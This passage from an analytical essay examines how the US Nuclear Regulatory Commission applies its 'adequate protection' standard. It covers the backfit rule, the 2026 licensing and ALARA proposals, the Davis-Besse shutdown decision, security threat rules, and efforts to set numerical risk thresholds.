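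These changes protect owners against a repeat of the 2015 order, but they also leave the adequate-protection label as the staff's only way to disregard cost. That gives the staff an incentive to overuse the label, though it is not evidence that they have.

### Executive Order 14300 and the proposal of July 2026

The White House has since taken up the owners' argument. Section 5(f) of Executive Order 14300, the May 2025 order to rewrite the NRC's regulations, directs the agency to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design once construction is under way. By then the owner has borrowed heavily, but the reactor is not yet producing electricity to sell.

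The NRC's answer is in its proposed rule of July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The relevant amendments concern certified designs, which the NRC approves in advance so that several companies can build the same reactor. Under section 52.63 of its regulations, the Commission may not impose a change on a certified design unless the change meets one of seven grounds. The proposal would delete the ground that a change contributes to "increased standardization", meaning that it keeps plants of the same design alike. It would also delete this ground from the parallel list in section 53.1263, which is in Part 53, the newer licensing route.

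The other six grounds would remain. In the current text of section 52.63, one of them is that a change is necessary for adequate protection, and another is that it is necessary for compliance with the regulations in force when the NRC certified the design. Deleting the standardization ground would not define adequate protection, so an owner who shared NUBARG's worry in 1987 would have the same worry under the new text.

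One of the proposed amendments would remove a restriction on the NRC. Before the Commission orders a change at a single plant that uses a certified design, it must now find special circumstances and consider whether they outweigh any loss of safety from making that plant different from the others. The proposal would keep the first requirement and drop the second. The NRC explains that it is hard to tell whether any one change would reduce safety by making plants less alike.

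The proposal helps owners more when they want to change a design themselves. Much of the experience behind it comes from Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, where the company had to seek approval for departures from the certified design that had little effect on safety. Under the proposal, a company could depart from some of the most protected parts of a design description without NRC approval if the change met a set of screening criteria. This would save builders time and money, but it has little to do with changes that the NRC demands.

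The executive order also seems to have sped up existing work more than it created a new threshold. In November 2024, six months before the order, the Commission approved a proposal to stop weighing standardization when a company asks to depart from a certified design. At a public meeting in January 2025 on options for making such departures easier, no member of the public who spoke objected.

The amendments are not final. The NRC allowed 45 days for comments after publication. Even if the Commission adopts them unchanged, existing plants licensed under Part 50, including Byron and Braidwood, will still depend on the backfit rule and its three exceptions.

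### When the regulator learns something new

The best reply to the owners is that an approval reflects only what engineers knew when they gave it, and they keep learning for as long as the plant runs. If an approval bound the agency, the plant's neighbours would carry the risk of every error in it. Investors can demand a higher return for regulatory risk and spread their money across other businesses, while the neighbours get no such return and few can easily move.

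Most owners would accept much of this. The condition NUBARG and others proposed would have let the NRC act on significant new information. The disagreement is about cases where nobody has learned anything new about the plant, but officials now think their predecessors accepted too much risk. Owners would apply the cost test to those cases. The NRC could have applied it at Byron and Braidwood, as Exelon asked.

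That is a fair answer when the agency can estimate how much a measure would improve safety. It is much weaker for rare accidents that engineers understand poorly. The estimated benefit of preventing them may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and the NRC has to show a substantial gain before it can act. The plant keeps running unchanged while the agency tries to show this.

The industry's wording would also have required information or an event that "clearly shows" the need for action, but clear evidence about a rare accident often comes only when the accident happens. Earlier signs are usually partial, such as an unexpected test result or a near miss at another plant, and an owner could have disputed whether each was significant or clear enough. The Commission's own 1985 wording required the agency to act where new information "indicates" that improvements are needed. This allows the NRC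 to act on weaker evidence, so it will sometimes order an expensive measure that later proves unnecessary.

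## The critics' view: the label is withheld to spare plant owners

Plant owners complain that officials invoke adequate protection too readily, but critics of the NRC object when officials study a hazard and conclude that adequate protection is not at stake. The cost test then applies, and the owner may avoid an expensive repair even though nobody has openly weighed money in setting the minimum. An owner can appeal an order, but a decision not to issue one may leave little on paper, and members of the public can rarely challenge it in court.

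The critics' suspicion is hard to test. Two officials might review the same worn pipe. One believes the risk is tolerable. The other has doubts but approves the plant because the repair would close it for a month. Both sign findings that the plant is adequately safe, and the findings may be identical. A later burst would not show which official signed, because the first may have misjudged the risk. Critics need other evidence, such as a record that officials discussed the owner's costs before settling the safety question, or a decision that broke the agency's own risk guidelines in the owner's favour.

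### The three cases of 1987

In its October 1987 comments, UCS accused the Commission of letting cost influence three decisions in which adequate protection was at stake. The Commission answered in a long footnote to the 1988 rule in the Federal Register.

One accusation concerned the pumps that push cooling water through a reactor. Two plants had pump shafts similar to some that had shown a high probability of shearing off elsewhere. Citing trade journal articles that quoted unnamed NRC sources, UCS claimed that the backfit rule had made the staff drop a plan to require inspections and analyses from the two owners. UCS argued that the rule kept the staff from asking how dangerous a fault was, because they would need to know the answer to justify asking.

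The Commission replied that the backfit rule had played no part. In April 1986 the staff had given both owners 20 days to send information about the shafts, including any analysis they had already done of a broken shaft. The staff may make such a request without considering cost. An earlier draft of the letter had asked for new analyses, under a provision that requires the staff to show that the potential importance of the safety issue justifies the burden on the owner. The staff decided to find out first whether the analyses existed, and learned that the owners had finished them or were working on them.

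The draft suggests that UCS's sources were right about a change of plan. But the Commission had an ordinary explanation, that it doesn't need to order work an owner has already done, and UCS had no evidence that money was the reason. UCS's point about the trap was stronger, because the staff do have to weigh the owner's burden before demanding new analysis of a problem they have not classed as a matter of adequate protection. The Commission answered that showing "potential" importance is easier than showing a substantial increase in safety, so the obstacle exists but is lower than UCS claimed.

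UCS also complained about the Mark I containment, an early General Electric design for the structure meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. It claimed that cost had blocked staff action that would have greatly reduced the estimated chance of the containment failing once the reactor core was damaged. The Commission did not deny that cost had played a part. It said that the staff had not finished studying the Mark I but had concluded, from the information it had, that the overall risk from severe accidents at these plants was not undue, so the staff could consider cost. It added that UCS had offered only unsupported assertions to the contrary.

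So cost did affect what the agency required, and the dispute was about whether the risk was already low enough for cost to count. The Commission admitted "substantial uncertainty" about how the containment would perform. Under the presumption of adequacy, such uncertainty favours the owner until somebody resolves it. That may be a poor rule for rare disasters, but it is a view about risk, and nothing in the footnote suggests that the staff chose it to save owners money. The Commission considered the design again after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, in Japan, and refused some of the measures its staff proposed.

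The remaining accusation concerned reactors designed by the Babcock and Wilcox Company. UCS had petitioned in February 1987 for immediate action to address what it considered undue risks at these plants. The head of the NRC's reactor office found no safety issue serious enough to suspend or revoke a licence, and he denied the petition on 19 October, six days after UCS filed its comments on the backfit rule. The Commission said that UCS's disagreement with him did not show that anyone had misused the standard.

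The Commission concluded that the Mark I and Babcock and Wilcox accusations reflected disagreement over what counts as adequate protection. UCS could have accepted that description. It had asked for written criteria because, without them, nobody outside the agency could tell such a disagreement from a favour to the plant owner.

### Davis-Besse: the order that the NRC did not issue

One of the Babcock and Wilcox reactors, Davis-Besse in northern Ohio, later gave critics a much better documented case. Its vessel has a six-inch-thick steel lid, called the head. Vertical tubes called nozzles pass through it and hold the machinery that controls the nuclear reaction. In the spring of 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. Such cracks are more dangerous than lengthwise ones because the nozzle could snap off and let the cooling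 water escape.

That August the NRC issued a bulletin asking owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, or to explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required shutting the reactor down. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked to wait until a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that the staff had good reason to expect trouble. All six of the other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and three had the more dangerous type of crack. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, quoted an internal NRC communication of 8 November 2001 in which a FirstEnergy vice president acknowledged "a high likelihood" of leaks.

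A leak from this part of the reactor would have violated the plant's operating requirements, but the NRC staff had no direct proof of a leak and believed they could not order a shutdown for a violation without such proof. UCS objected that the agency would probably never order a shutdown if it always needed irrefutable proof. GAO called the situation a Catch-22 because the NRC could get the proof only by shutting the plant down and looking. UCS had described much the same problem in 1987.

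The staff therefore drafted an order on another ground, that a potentially hazardous condition might exist. On 21 November the head of the reactor office sent it to the commissioners for information. At the end of the month NRC officials told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade them not to issue it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to run the reactor at 598°F instead of 605°F, which would slow the cracking. It also offered to assign an operator to start the emergency cooling if a nozzle failed, and to shut down by 16 February 2002. The NRC accepted within days.

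When FirstEnergy inspected the reactor, it found three cracked nozzles, roughly as the staff had predicted. It also found a pineapple-sized hole through the steel of the head, which the staff had not predicted. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through the cracks and eaten away the steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water. The lining was not designed to hold pressure and had begun to bulge. GAO wrote that the core would probably have melted if the lining had given way and the backup systems had failed.

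### Did the owner's finances decide the date?

The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, concluded in a report of 30 December 2002 that the finances of Davis-Besse's owner had mattered a great deal. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, and his fellow commissioners quoted and answered all five of the report's findings in their reply, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve 2003).

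The Inspector General found that the staff's decision to let the plant run past 31 December was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He linked this to an agency performance goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on owners. He also thought the staff had come to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance of safety should have been enough. He reported that the head of the reactor office had said adequate protection could not be assured without the inspections, yet told investigators that he had never intended to issue the order, because he lacked a regulatory basis for it.

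The commissioners unanimously rejected four of the findings and accepted the fifth only in part. Meserve wrote that the agency considers burdens on owners only after it is satisfied that there is adequate protection, and that the staff had done so. The relevant experts had all agreed that no significant safety concern ruled out running the plant until 16 February. The bulletin had always let owners argue for a later date. The inspection confirmed the staff's predictions about cracking, but they had not known about the corrosion, so he thought it unfair to judge their decision by it. No senior official remembered the doubts attributed to the head of the reactor office. Meserve conceded that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner. They published their safety evaluation in December 2002, a year after the decision.

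The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. FirstEnergy plainly wanted to wait because a shutdown would cost it money. Under the 1987 ruling, the NRC may take that cost into account for a plant that is already adequately safe. The Inspector General's finding about money therefore shows a breach of the law only if the staff had not first honestly concluded that the plant was adequately safe. His best evidence is the official's remark that adequate protection could not be assured without the inspections. Meserve answered that FirstEnergy was going to carry them out anyway and that only the date was undecided.

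GAO criticised the decision but did not attribute it to the owner's finances in the summary of its findings. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so the staff used guidance for reviewing licence changes, which sets out five safety principles. In mid-September they concluded that Davis-Besse met only the principle on compliance with inspection requirements, and they later decided that it probably did not meet that one either. GAO could not establish whether or how the plant had come to meet the principles by the time the NRC accepted the February date.

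GAO hired three professors of engineering to examine the NRC's risk estimate, and concluded that it was flawed and too low. The staff had not calculated how uncertain the estimate was, and the consultants believed the uncertainty would have been large enough to make its value questionable. Even this low estimate exceeded the level of risk the NRC generally accepts. GAO called the process not credible, but said the records were too thin for it to judge whether the decision itself was reasonable.

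GAO's evidence may help the critics more than the Inspector General's does. It shows that officials went ahead even though their own figure was higher than they would normally allow. That fits the theory that they were sparing the owner, but it also fits more innocent explanations, such as confidence in the predictions about cracking, which proved correct, or too much trust in an owner the agency had rated a good performer.

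The staff also had bad information. In a letter to GAO, the NRC (2004) complained that the draft report did not give a balanced picture of the agency's actions, and pointed out that the NRC has to rely on owners to tell it the truth. FirstEnergy had not done so. *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* (EHS Today, 2006) reports that the company's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay what was then the largest fine ever imposed on a nuclear plant operator, and that prosecutors charged two former employees and a former contractor. UCS's David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer, told Ideastream (2002) that by 1998 boric acid lay so thick on the vessel that workers could not see the metal beneath it.

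The agency still bears some blame. Its own inspectors at the plant knew about the deposits on the head and the air monitors clogged with boric acid, but did not realise what they meant. France and Japan had taken cracked nozzles more seriously. France required extensive inspections at every refuelling, and Japan replaced the heads it considered most vulnerable before anyone found a crack. The NRC had rated the danger as low for years before FirstEnergy asked for its delay, so its tolerance of the problem did not begin with that request.

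Cost clearly influenced the date at Davis-Besse. The surviving evidence isn't enough to determine whether it also influenced the finding that the date was safe, largely because the staff did not write down their reasoning at the time. GAO recommended specific guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant. The NRC declined, saying it already had enough. By then it had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in 28 years, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where inspectors had found control room staff asleep in 1987.

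### The attackers a plant must be able to repel

Critics argued more directly about security, because the limit they objected to there was part of the agency's published policy. The NRC requires each owner to defend its plant against a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers the plant's guards must be able to repel. Details such as the number of attackers are secret. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the agency ordered owners to defend against a stronger threat, and in March 2007 it wrote a revised version into its regulations.

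The Commission described the threat as the largest that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against. It did not require owners to be able to stop an aircraft. It left that to the military and aviation authorities and relied on measures to limit the damage if a plane got through.

Critics replied that the strength of a terrorist group does not depend on who employs the guards. If a likely attack would overwhelm a private force, the plant lacks adequate protection, and the agency must find another way to provide it. They also argued that the word "reasonably" brings in cost. Consider a hypothetical plant that needs 20 guards on duty to repel five attackers and 60 to repel fifteen. A private company can hire 60 guards. If somebody decides that it would be unreasonable to expect this, the most likely reason is the cost of wages. Cost would then have affected the minimum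 before anyone checked whether a particular plant met it.

The word "reasonably" in the phrase could also mark where a company's responsibility ends and the government's begins. Private guards cannot lawfully do everything that soldiers can, and a longstanding NRC regulation excuses owners from defending against enemies of the United States. On this reading, the same limit would apply to an owner with unlimited money.

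Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, which campaigns against California's Diablo Canyon plant, challenged the rule in court. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected their challenge in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). It accepted the agency's decision to leave air defence to other parts of the government, and it did not treat the rule's limit to threats that private guards can handle as a hidden cost test.

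The ruling is hard to fault on the wording alone, since the limit has a plausible meaning unrelated to money. But there was some other evidence. In a 2006 review of how the NRC had revised the threat, GAO reported that the staff had changed parts of their draft after the industry objected. GAO thought the way the staff collected comments created the appearance that the industry's view of what was feasible had influenced the result. That appearance doesn't prove influence, and owners know things about guarding a plant that officials may not. But "feasible" could mean affordable, and because the details are secret, outsiders cannot check which objections persuaded the staff.

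### Radiation doses below the limit

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop one of its oldest radiation rules, and critics again accused it of using adequate protection to ask less of owners. For about fifty years the rule has required owners to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The agency also limits doses to 5 rem a year for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public (the rem is a unit of radiation dose). McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, described the limits as setting a maximum and ALARA as pushing doses as far below it as was practical.

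According to *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, the NRC would remove the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) and keep the dose limits, which it considers sufficient for adequate protection. If the limits are sufficient, ALARA has only ever required more than adequate protection, and the agency may weigh its cost and drop it. ALARA already allowed for cost, because owners only had to do what was "reasonably" achievable.

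Critics think that without ALARA, plant owners would do little more than meet the dose limit. AIP reported that the NRC's proposed rule still treats the linear no-threshold model as the most appropriate basis for radiation protection. Under this model, cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no level at which it disappears, so a worker who receives 4 rem a year runs four times the added risk of one who receives 1 rem, though both are within the limit. ALARA obliged the owner to reduce the first worker's dose if it could do so at reasonable expense. Without that duty, an owner who stays just inside the limit has done most of what the NRC asks. Edwin Lyman of UCS said in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that companies would lose their incentive to maintain the practices that have protected workers and the public.

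When the NRC last overhauled these standards, in 1991, ALARA was in force. The agency may have judged a maximum of 5 rem adequate partly because ALARA kept most doses well below it. The NRC can answer that it has not changed the limits, but workers' protection came from the limits and ALARA together.

The proposal would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which owners take more precautions as doses rise. A worker expected to receive more than 100 millirem a year must have radiation training, and above 500 millirem the owner must monitor that worker's dose individually. A worker could also receive up to 10 rem in one year, twice the annual limit, if the total over five years stayed within 25 rem.

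Below the limits, owners could use a cost-benefit calculation to decide whether to take a precaution. NRC guidance nominally values each "person-rem" avoided (one rem spared to one person) at $5,200. Suppose, using invented figures, that a $100,000 shield would spare 20 workers a tenth of a rem each per year for five years. That is 10 person-rem, worth $52,000, so the owner could leave the shield out and let the workers take the dose.

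The agency would also raise its level for radioactive releases into the environment from 10 to 25 millirem a year. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reported the NRC's estimate that this would raise the added risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 4 to 9 in 10,000. An owner who exceeded 25 millirem would have to consider corrective action, but could propose a higher level, below 100, if the action cost too much. According to ASNT (2026), David Garmon of the NRC staff said that 25 millirem is a threshold for reporting releases and that owners must still monitor them down to zero.

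The NRC wants the change mainly because nobody knows when a dose is low enough. It argues that inspectors and owners have treated ALARA as a demand to keep reducing doses "without a reasonable stopping point". Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compared this to a road with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour and a second rule telling drivers to go as slowly as reasonably achievable. He believes removing the uncertainty will especially help designers of small new reactors. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, agreed that ALARA had forced companies into ever stricter measures, though she thought the original idea was fair.

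This is a real problem, but the NRC used to have an answer to it. When it rejected petitions to drop ALARA a few years ago, it explained that owners comply by taking reasonable measures and do not have to reach the lowest possible dose. The agency says it still holds this view but that enforcement has been inconsistent. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), written by a group of former Environmental Protection Agency staff, argued that clearer guidance with explicit stopping points could fix the inconsistency. The NRC considered clarifying the requirement but decided this would probably not work.

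The NRC has published an estimate that the changes will save the industry $9.53 million a year. The Environmental Protection Network divided this among more than 17,000 licences, which include hospitals and other users of radioactive material, and got about $560 each. With savings that small, it is hard to believe that the NRC is making the changes to spare existing owners money, though the estimate may leave out what the builders of new reactors would gain. Nieh has said that the reforms respond to urgent demand for electricity, including from data centres.

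The remaining disagreement is about risk, and the NRC's analysis of it is thin. The Environmental Protection Network found that the draft had listed greater exposure of workers and the public under benefits and described the health effects as "of unknown magnitude that is expected to be minimal". The agency could have used the linear model to estimate these effects, as it did for releases into the environment.

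Nieh's complaint about "reasonably" also applies to "adequate", which the Commission has declined to define since 1988. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, supports the graded approach and likes the phrase "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". But she told Nuclear News that "just saying something is adequate" does not necessarily make it so.

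## The case for a written or numerical definition

Owners and safety campaigners make opposite complaints, but both may arise because nobody has written down what adequate protection means. Whichever side is right about the NRC's past conduct, a definition would help owners predict its orders and help campaigners show when it should have issued one.

In 1988 the Commission thought its safety goals might eventually lead to a numerical definition of adequate protection, and the agency already had most of the figures it would need.

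### The safety goals of 1986

The Commission approved the safety goals a few months after the Chernobyl accident. The policy has two general aims. People who live near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be no greater than the risk from other practical ways of generating electricity. Each aim has a numerical target, called a quantitative health objective.

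One objective covers deaths soon after an accident at the plant. For an average person living within a mile, the yearly chance of such a death should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the chance of dying in any other kind of accident. Accidents kill roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the limit is 5 in 10 million. The other objective covers cancer deaths among people within ten miles, and sets the limit at 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes. Cancer kills roughly 2 in 1,000 Americans a year, so the limit is 2 in a million.

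These objectives are hard to apply to a particular plant because an analyst has to estimate the chance of each serious accident, the amount of radioactive material that would escape, where the wind would carry it and how many people would still be there. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that reviews safety questions for the Commission, thought it impractical to rely on the objectives alone for routine work.

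The NRC therefore uses two simpler figures. Core damage frequency should be below 1 in 10,000 a year, a benchmark the Commission approved in June 1990. Large early release frequency, the yearly chance that a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate, should be below 1 in 100,000. According to *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Callan, 1998), the staff derived the release figure from the objective on early deaths. That objective, 5 in 10 million a year, is one twentieth of the release figure, so a plant at the release limit still meets it if a release would kill no more than one in twenty of the people within a mile.

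The core damage figure is stricter than the health objectives require. Damaged fuel usually stays inside the containment, so a plant could damage its core fairly often without killing anyone outside. The advisory committee noted that the health objectives alone might allow a core damage frequency above 1 in 1,000 per year. In a fleet of 100 reactors, that would mean a damaged core about every ten years, compared with about one a century at 1 in 10,000 per year.

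The 1986 policy also suggested limiting the chance of a large release to 1 in a million a year. The staff tried to define "large release" to fit this figure, but every version was significantly stricter than the health objectives. The Commission agreed to drop the work in 1993.

### Why the goals do not define adequate protection

In its June 1990 instructions to the staff, the Commission said that the safety goals define "how safe is safe enough", which it explained as how far the staff should go when proposing safety improvements, including those that have to pass the cost test. Adequate protection is the least an owner must do, and a plant can be well above that minimum and still fall short of the goals.

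The Commission added that it did not consider a generic definition of adequate protection necessary, which fits its 1988 preference for case-by-case judgment. The safety goals were instead meant for checking whether the regulations were working, and the 1986 policy ruled out enforcing the goals against individual plants.

Making the goals a legal minimum would also have been difficult in practice. In July 1997 the NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, pointed out that several operating plants did not meet the core damage figure of 1 in 10,000, according to their owners' examinations. If that figure had been the legal minimum, the NRC would have had to order repairs at those plants regardless of cost, or close them.

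### The advisory committee's number

The advisory committee proposed a more ambitious use of the goals in an April 1997 letter, which Callan attached to his paper. It suggested that the Commission might, in the longer term, replace "adequate protection" with a quantified level of acceptable risk. The committee thought that the public did not understand the existing concept, because few people know the regulations or the engineering behind them. A number would also give everyone who lives near a plant more equal protection. One member, T. S. Kress, went further and proposed that the objective on early deaths should eventually replace adequate protection in enforcement, an idea he called somewhat radical.

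The committee also asked what number the existing standard implied. Every licensed plant provides adequate protection by definition, so the standard must allow at least as much risk as the riskiest licensed plant poses. Suppose, for illustration, that four licensed plants had core damage frequencies of 2, 5, 9 and 20 in 100,000 a year. Adequate protection would then have to allow at least 20 in 100,000, or twice the benchmark. The committee thought it likely that some real plants were above the safety goals, and concluded that, if so, a number for adequate protection would have to be laxer than the goals.

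This reasoning accurately describes what the NRC has accepted, but it is a poor way to set a standard, because a plant the NRC had licensed by mistake would set the minimum for all the others. The committee also had to leave out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because nobody could quantify them. And it expected plants above the goals to reduce their risk "within the confines of the backfit rule", so most improvements would still have to pass the cost test.

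Callan's staff took no position on how the goals should relate to adequate protection. They found no urgent safety problem that a revised policy would solve, and recommended waiting a year. They had estimated that a revision would take about two full-time employees and $100,000 a year for two years, a small sum for a question that had been open since the 1980s. But the people with the right expertise were also reviewing how individual plants wanted to use risk figures, and the staff gave that work priority.

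### The zone of presumptive adequate protection

By July 1999, pressure for a definition had grown. In hearings a year earlier, Congress had criticised the NRC's safety decisions as inconsistent and hard to follow. GAO had made similar criticisms. In a draft report, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, had called for a clear definition of adequate protection.

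Travers (1999), in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*, divided regulation into three tiers. The first two are those of the 1987 ruling, and the third covers plants that are already safer than the goals, where further requirements are not justified. The goals mark where the NRC should stop adding requirements, but no figure marks where it may begin to consider cost. Owners and critics argue about this last boundary, and Travers acknowledged that the scheme "could benefit from a definition" there.

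Travers offered an alternative to a definition, a "zone of presumptive adequate protection". The NRC would choose a set of thresholds, some numerical and some descriptive, and presume that a plant that met them was adequately safe, much as it already presumes that a plant is safe if it complies with the regulations. A plant that missed a threshold would not automatically fail, but the staff would have to look more closely at the relevant factors, including risk, before deciding whether it had adequate protection. Travers traced the approach to the same 1973 Maine Yankee decision that the D.C. Circuit relied on in 1987.

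A numerical threshold that triggered a closer review would have solved Jackson's problem, because the NRC would not have had to close every plant above 1 in 10,000. At Davis-Besse, the staff's own high risk estimate would have required such a review. They might still have let the plant run until February, but they would have had to work through the reasons first.

The scheme's weakness is that the closer review ends in the same undefined judgment. An owner whose plant missed a threshold would not know what else it had to show, and a campaigner could still suspect that officials had been lenient. But both would know from the thresholds which cases needed an explanation.

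Travers requested nine months to study whether the agency could write a broader set of safety principles, which might include a definition. He warned that such principles would not be enforceable on their own and that applying them might require new rules. The Commission never adopted the zone.

### Two proposals after Fukushima

After an earthquake and tsunami led to the meltdown of three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, the NRC asked a task force of senior staff to review the agency's rules. US measures for beyond-design-basis events (accidents more severe than those a plant was designed to withstand) had accumulated piece by piece, some as regulations and others as voluntary industry initiatives. The task force's July 2011 report called this a patchwork, and its first recommendation was to replace it with a coherent framework for adequate protection.

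The NRC gave a similar history in its July 2026 proposal on reactor licensing. Operating experience had drawn attention to station blackout, the complete loss of alternating-current power, and to the failure of a reactor to shut down automatically. The agency added rules on both dangers in response, without first deciding which severe accidents a plant should survive.

The task force's framework would have made protection against some of these events part of adequate protection. This would have been a kind of written definition. It would have specified a class of accidents for which cost was not considered, but not how much risk was acceptable.

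Another group, led by Commissioner George Apostolakis, published *A Proposed Risk Management Regulatory Framework* (NUREG-2150) in April 2012. The group agreed with the 2011 task force that accidents beyond the design basis needed a formal category, which it called "design enhancement". The NRC would use risk estimates to decide what belonged in the category and would apply it site by site. Unlike the task force, the group wanted the agency to consider costs in this category.

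The commissioners ordered the most urgent measures in 2012 and took up the task force's first recommendation more slowly. In 2014 they declined to approve the main parts of the staff's plan for carrying it out, and told the staff to reconsider those parts together with the risk management proposal. In 2016 they accepted the staff's advice to keep the existing framework. The staff's reasons were mostly practical. They believed existing regulation already kept plants adequately safe, and that a new framework would take a lot of work without a clear gain in safety.

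Counting only gains in safety is a sensible way to judge a new pump, but it suits a definition less well. Most supporters of a clearer framework wanted to be able to predict and check the NRC's decisions, and did not claim that the framework would immediately make plants safer. An agency that counts only gains in safety will give little weight to those aims.

### Numbers for new reactors

The NRC could set a numerical standard for reactors not yet built without closing old plants that might not meet it. It had a chance to do so when Congress told it in 2019 to write a licensing route for any reactor technology, which became Part 53.

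The NRC staff's 2023 draft rule made the two health objectives limits that applicants would have to meet, with annual risks of 5 in 10 million for early death and 2 in a million for cancer. Industry groups objected that this would turn a policy goal into a legal requirement. In 2024 the Commission had the staff remove the objectives, and the version it published for comment that October asked applicants to propose a "comprehensive risk metric" for their own designs. The NRC received 152 submissions on that version, containing 915 comments, and its replies on the safety criteria run to about twenty pages (NRC 2026).

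The industry's objection has some merit. The Commission wrote the health objectives as targets for the whole system of regulation, and a plant can miss a target without being unsafe. If the NRC put the same figures into a rule, the designer of a small reactor would have to prove a risk of less than 1 in a million with no operating history to draw on. A court might also conclude that the NRC had unintentionally defined adequate protection.

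Letting applicants propose their own metrics provides less consistency than putting a number in the rule, because two companies could propose different measures. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) recommended that the NRC and industry hold workshops to develop specific metrics that applicants could use and NRC staff could review. According to the paper, a metric could not establish adequate protection by itself but could contribute to the finding, along with other safety limits and licensing requirements.

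### The thresholds of July 2026

Section 5(h) of Executive Order 14300 calls for numbers more directly. It tells the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" where feasible, so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC responded in its July 2026 proposal with two new definitions and a draft guide, DG-1454.

The definitions separate design basis events from beyond-design-basis events. A plant must be able to cope with design basis events using equipment that meets the strictest quality requirements, and the designer must analyse them with deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The NRC would accept less demanding treatment of events beyond the design basis. The current list of design basis events comes mostly from a review manual for large water-cooled reactors, and parts of it make little sense for other designs.

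DG-1454 would sort events into these categories mainly by how often the first failure happens, such as a pipe breaking or the grid failing, along with some qualitative criteria. The NRC considered sorting by the whole chain of failures that leads to an accident, but estimating how often each chain occurs would usually take a full risk assessment, which Part 50 does not require. The frequency of the first failure is easier to estimate because there are records of similar failures at other plants.

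The thresholds would appear in the guide, not the rule, so an applicant could justify a different approach without asking for an exemption. The NRC already uses figures like this for natural hazards. Its tornado guidance, for example, uses a wind speed that has about a 1 in 10 million chance of occurring at the site in any year.

Ranking events by how often the first failure occurs can put them in a different order from their risk. If a pump fails once in 100 years, and the backup systems then fail once in 100,000 attempts, the yearly chance of core damage from this cause is 1 in 10 million. A flood that has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 and disables every safety system at once would be 100 times more likely to damage the core, but it would rank much lower by first failure. The NRC has other ways to catch the flood, including its qualitative criteria and separate guidance on natural hazards,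 so the example is a reason to check the thresholds but does not prove that they would fail.

This would affect adequate protection indirectly, through the presumption of adequacy, without defining the term. The agency acknowledges that the new definition could exclude some events as not credible, unless a regulation specifically addresses them. A designer would then have no duty to analyse such an event, and the plant would still be presumed to provide adequate protection. The frequency at which an event stops being credible would in effect become part of the minimum required for adequate protection. The definitions would apply to applications submitted from 180 days after a final rule takes effect, and existing owners could choose to adopt them.

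The same proposal would give risk figures a larger role in section 50.59 of the regulations, which lets an owner alter its plant without NRC approval if the change would not increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident more than minimally. Owners could cite small changes in core damage frequency and large early release frequency as evidence that they met this test. Power Magazine reported that these figures would supplement the older engineering analysis, not replace it.

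The NRC has mostly used its numbers to decide when it can leave a plant alone. The safety goals help the staff screen out backfits at plants that are already safe enough, and the proposed use in section 50.59 would let owners skip a review. Travers's thresholds would also have brought more scrutiny to plants that missed them.

### Which side of the line?

Suppose the Commission adopted a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year as the minimum standard. A hypothetical plant has a mean estimate of 8 in 100,000 and an upper estimate of 3 in 10,000.

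Both figures come from the same calculation. Analysts give a range of failure rates to every important pump, valve and human action, then run the model thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges. The mean is the average of the results, and the upper estimate is usually the level that only 5 per cent of them exceed. This plant's mean is 20 per cent below the line, but its upper estimate is three times over it.

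Analysts often assume that such answers follow a lognormal distribution, a curve with a long tail of high values. Two such curves fit the plant's figures, and they put the chance that the true risk is above the line at about 14 per cent and about 20 per cent. So the plant is probably below the line, but a regulator who relied on the mean would be wrong about one such plant in five to seven.

Current practice would treat the plant as below the line. The 1986 policy compares means with the health objectives. The advisory committee also recommended means in general, but warned that a few very high answers can have a large effect on the average. Where the range is very wide, it wanted the staff to find out why before relying on the mean. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*, which the staff use when an owner asks to change its licence, also uses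 means. Under this guide, a plant below 1 in 10,000 may usually add up to 1 in 100,000 if it meets the other conditions, so this plant's risk could rise to 9 in 100,000.

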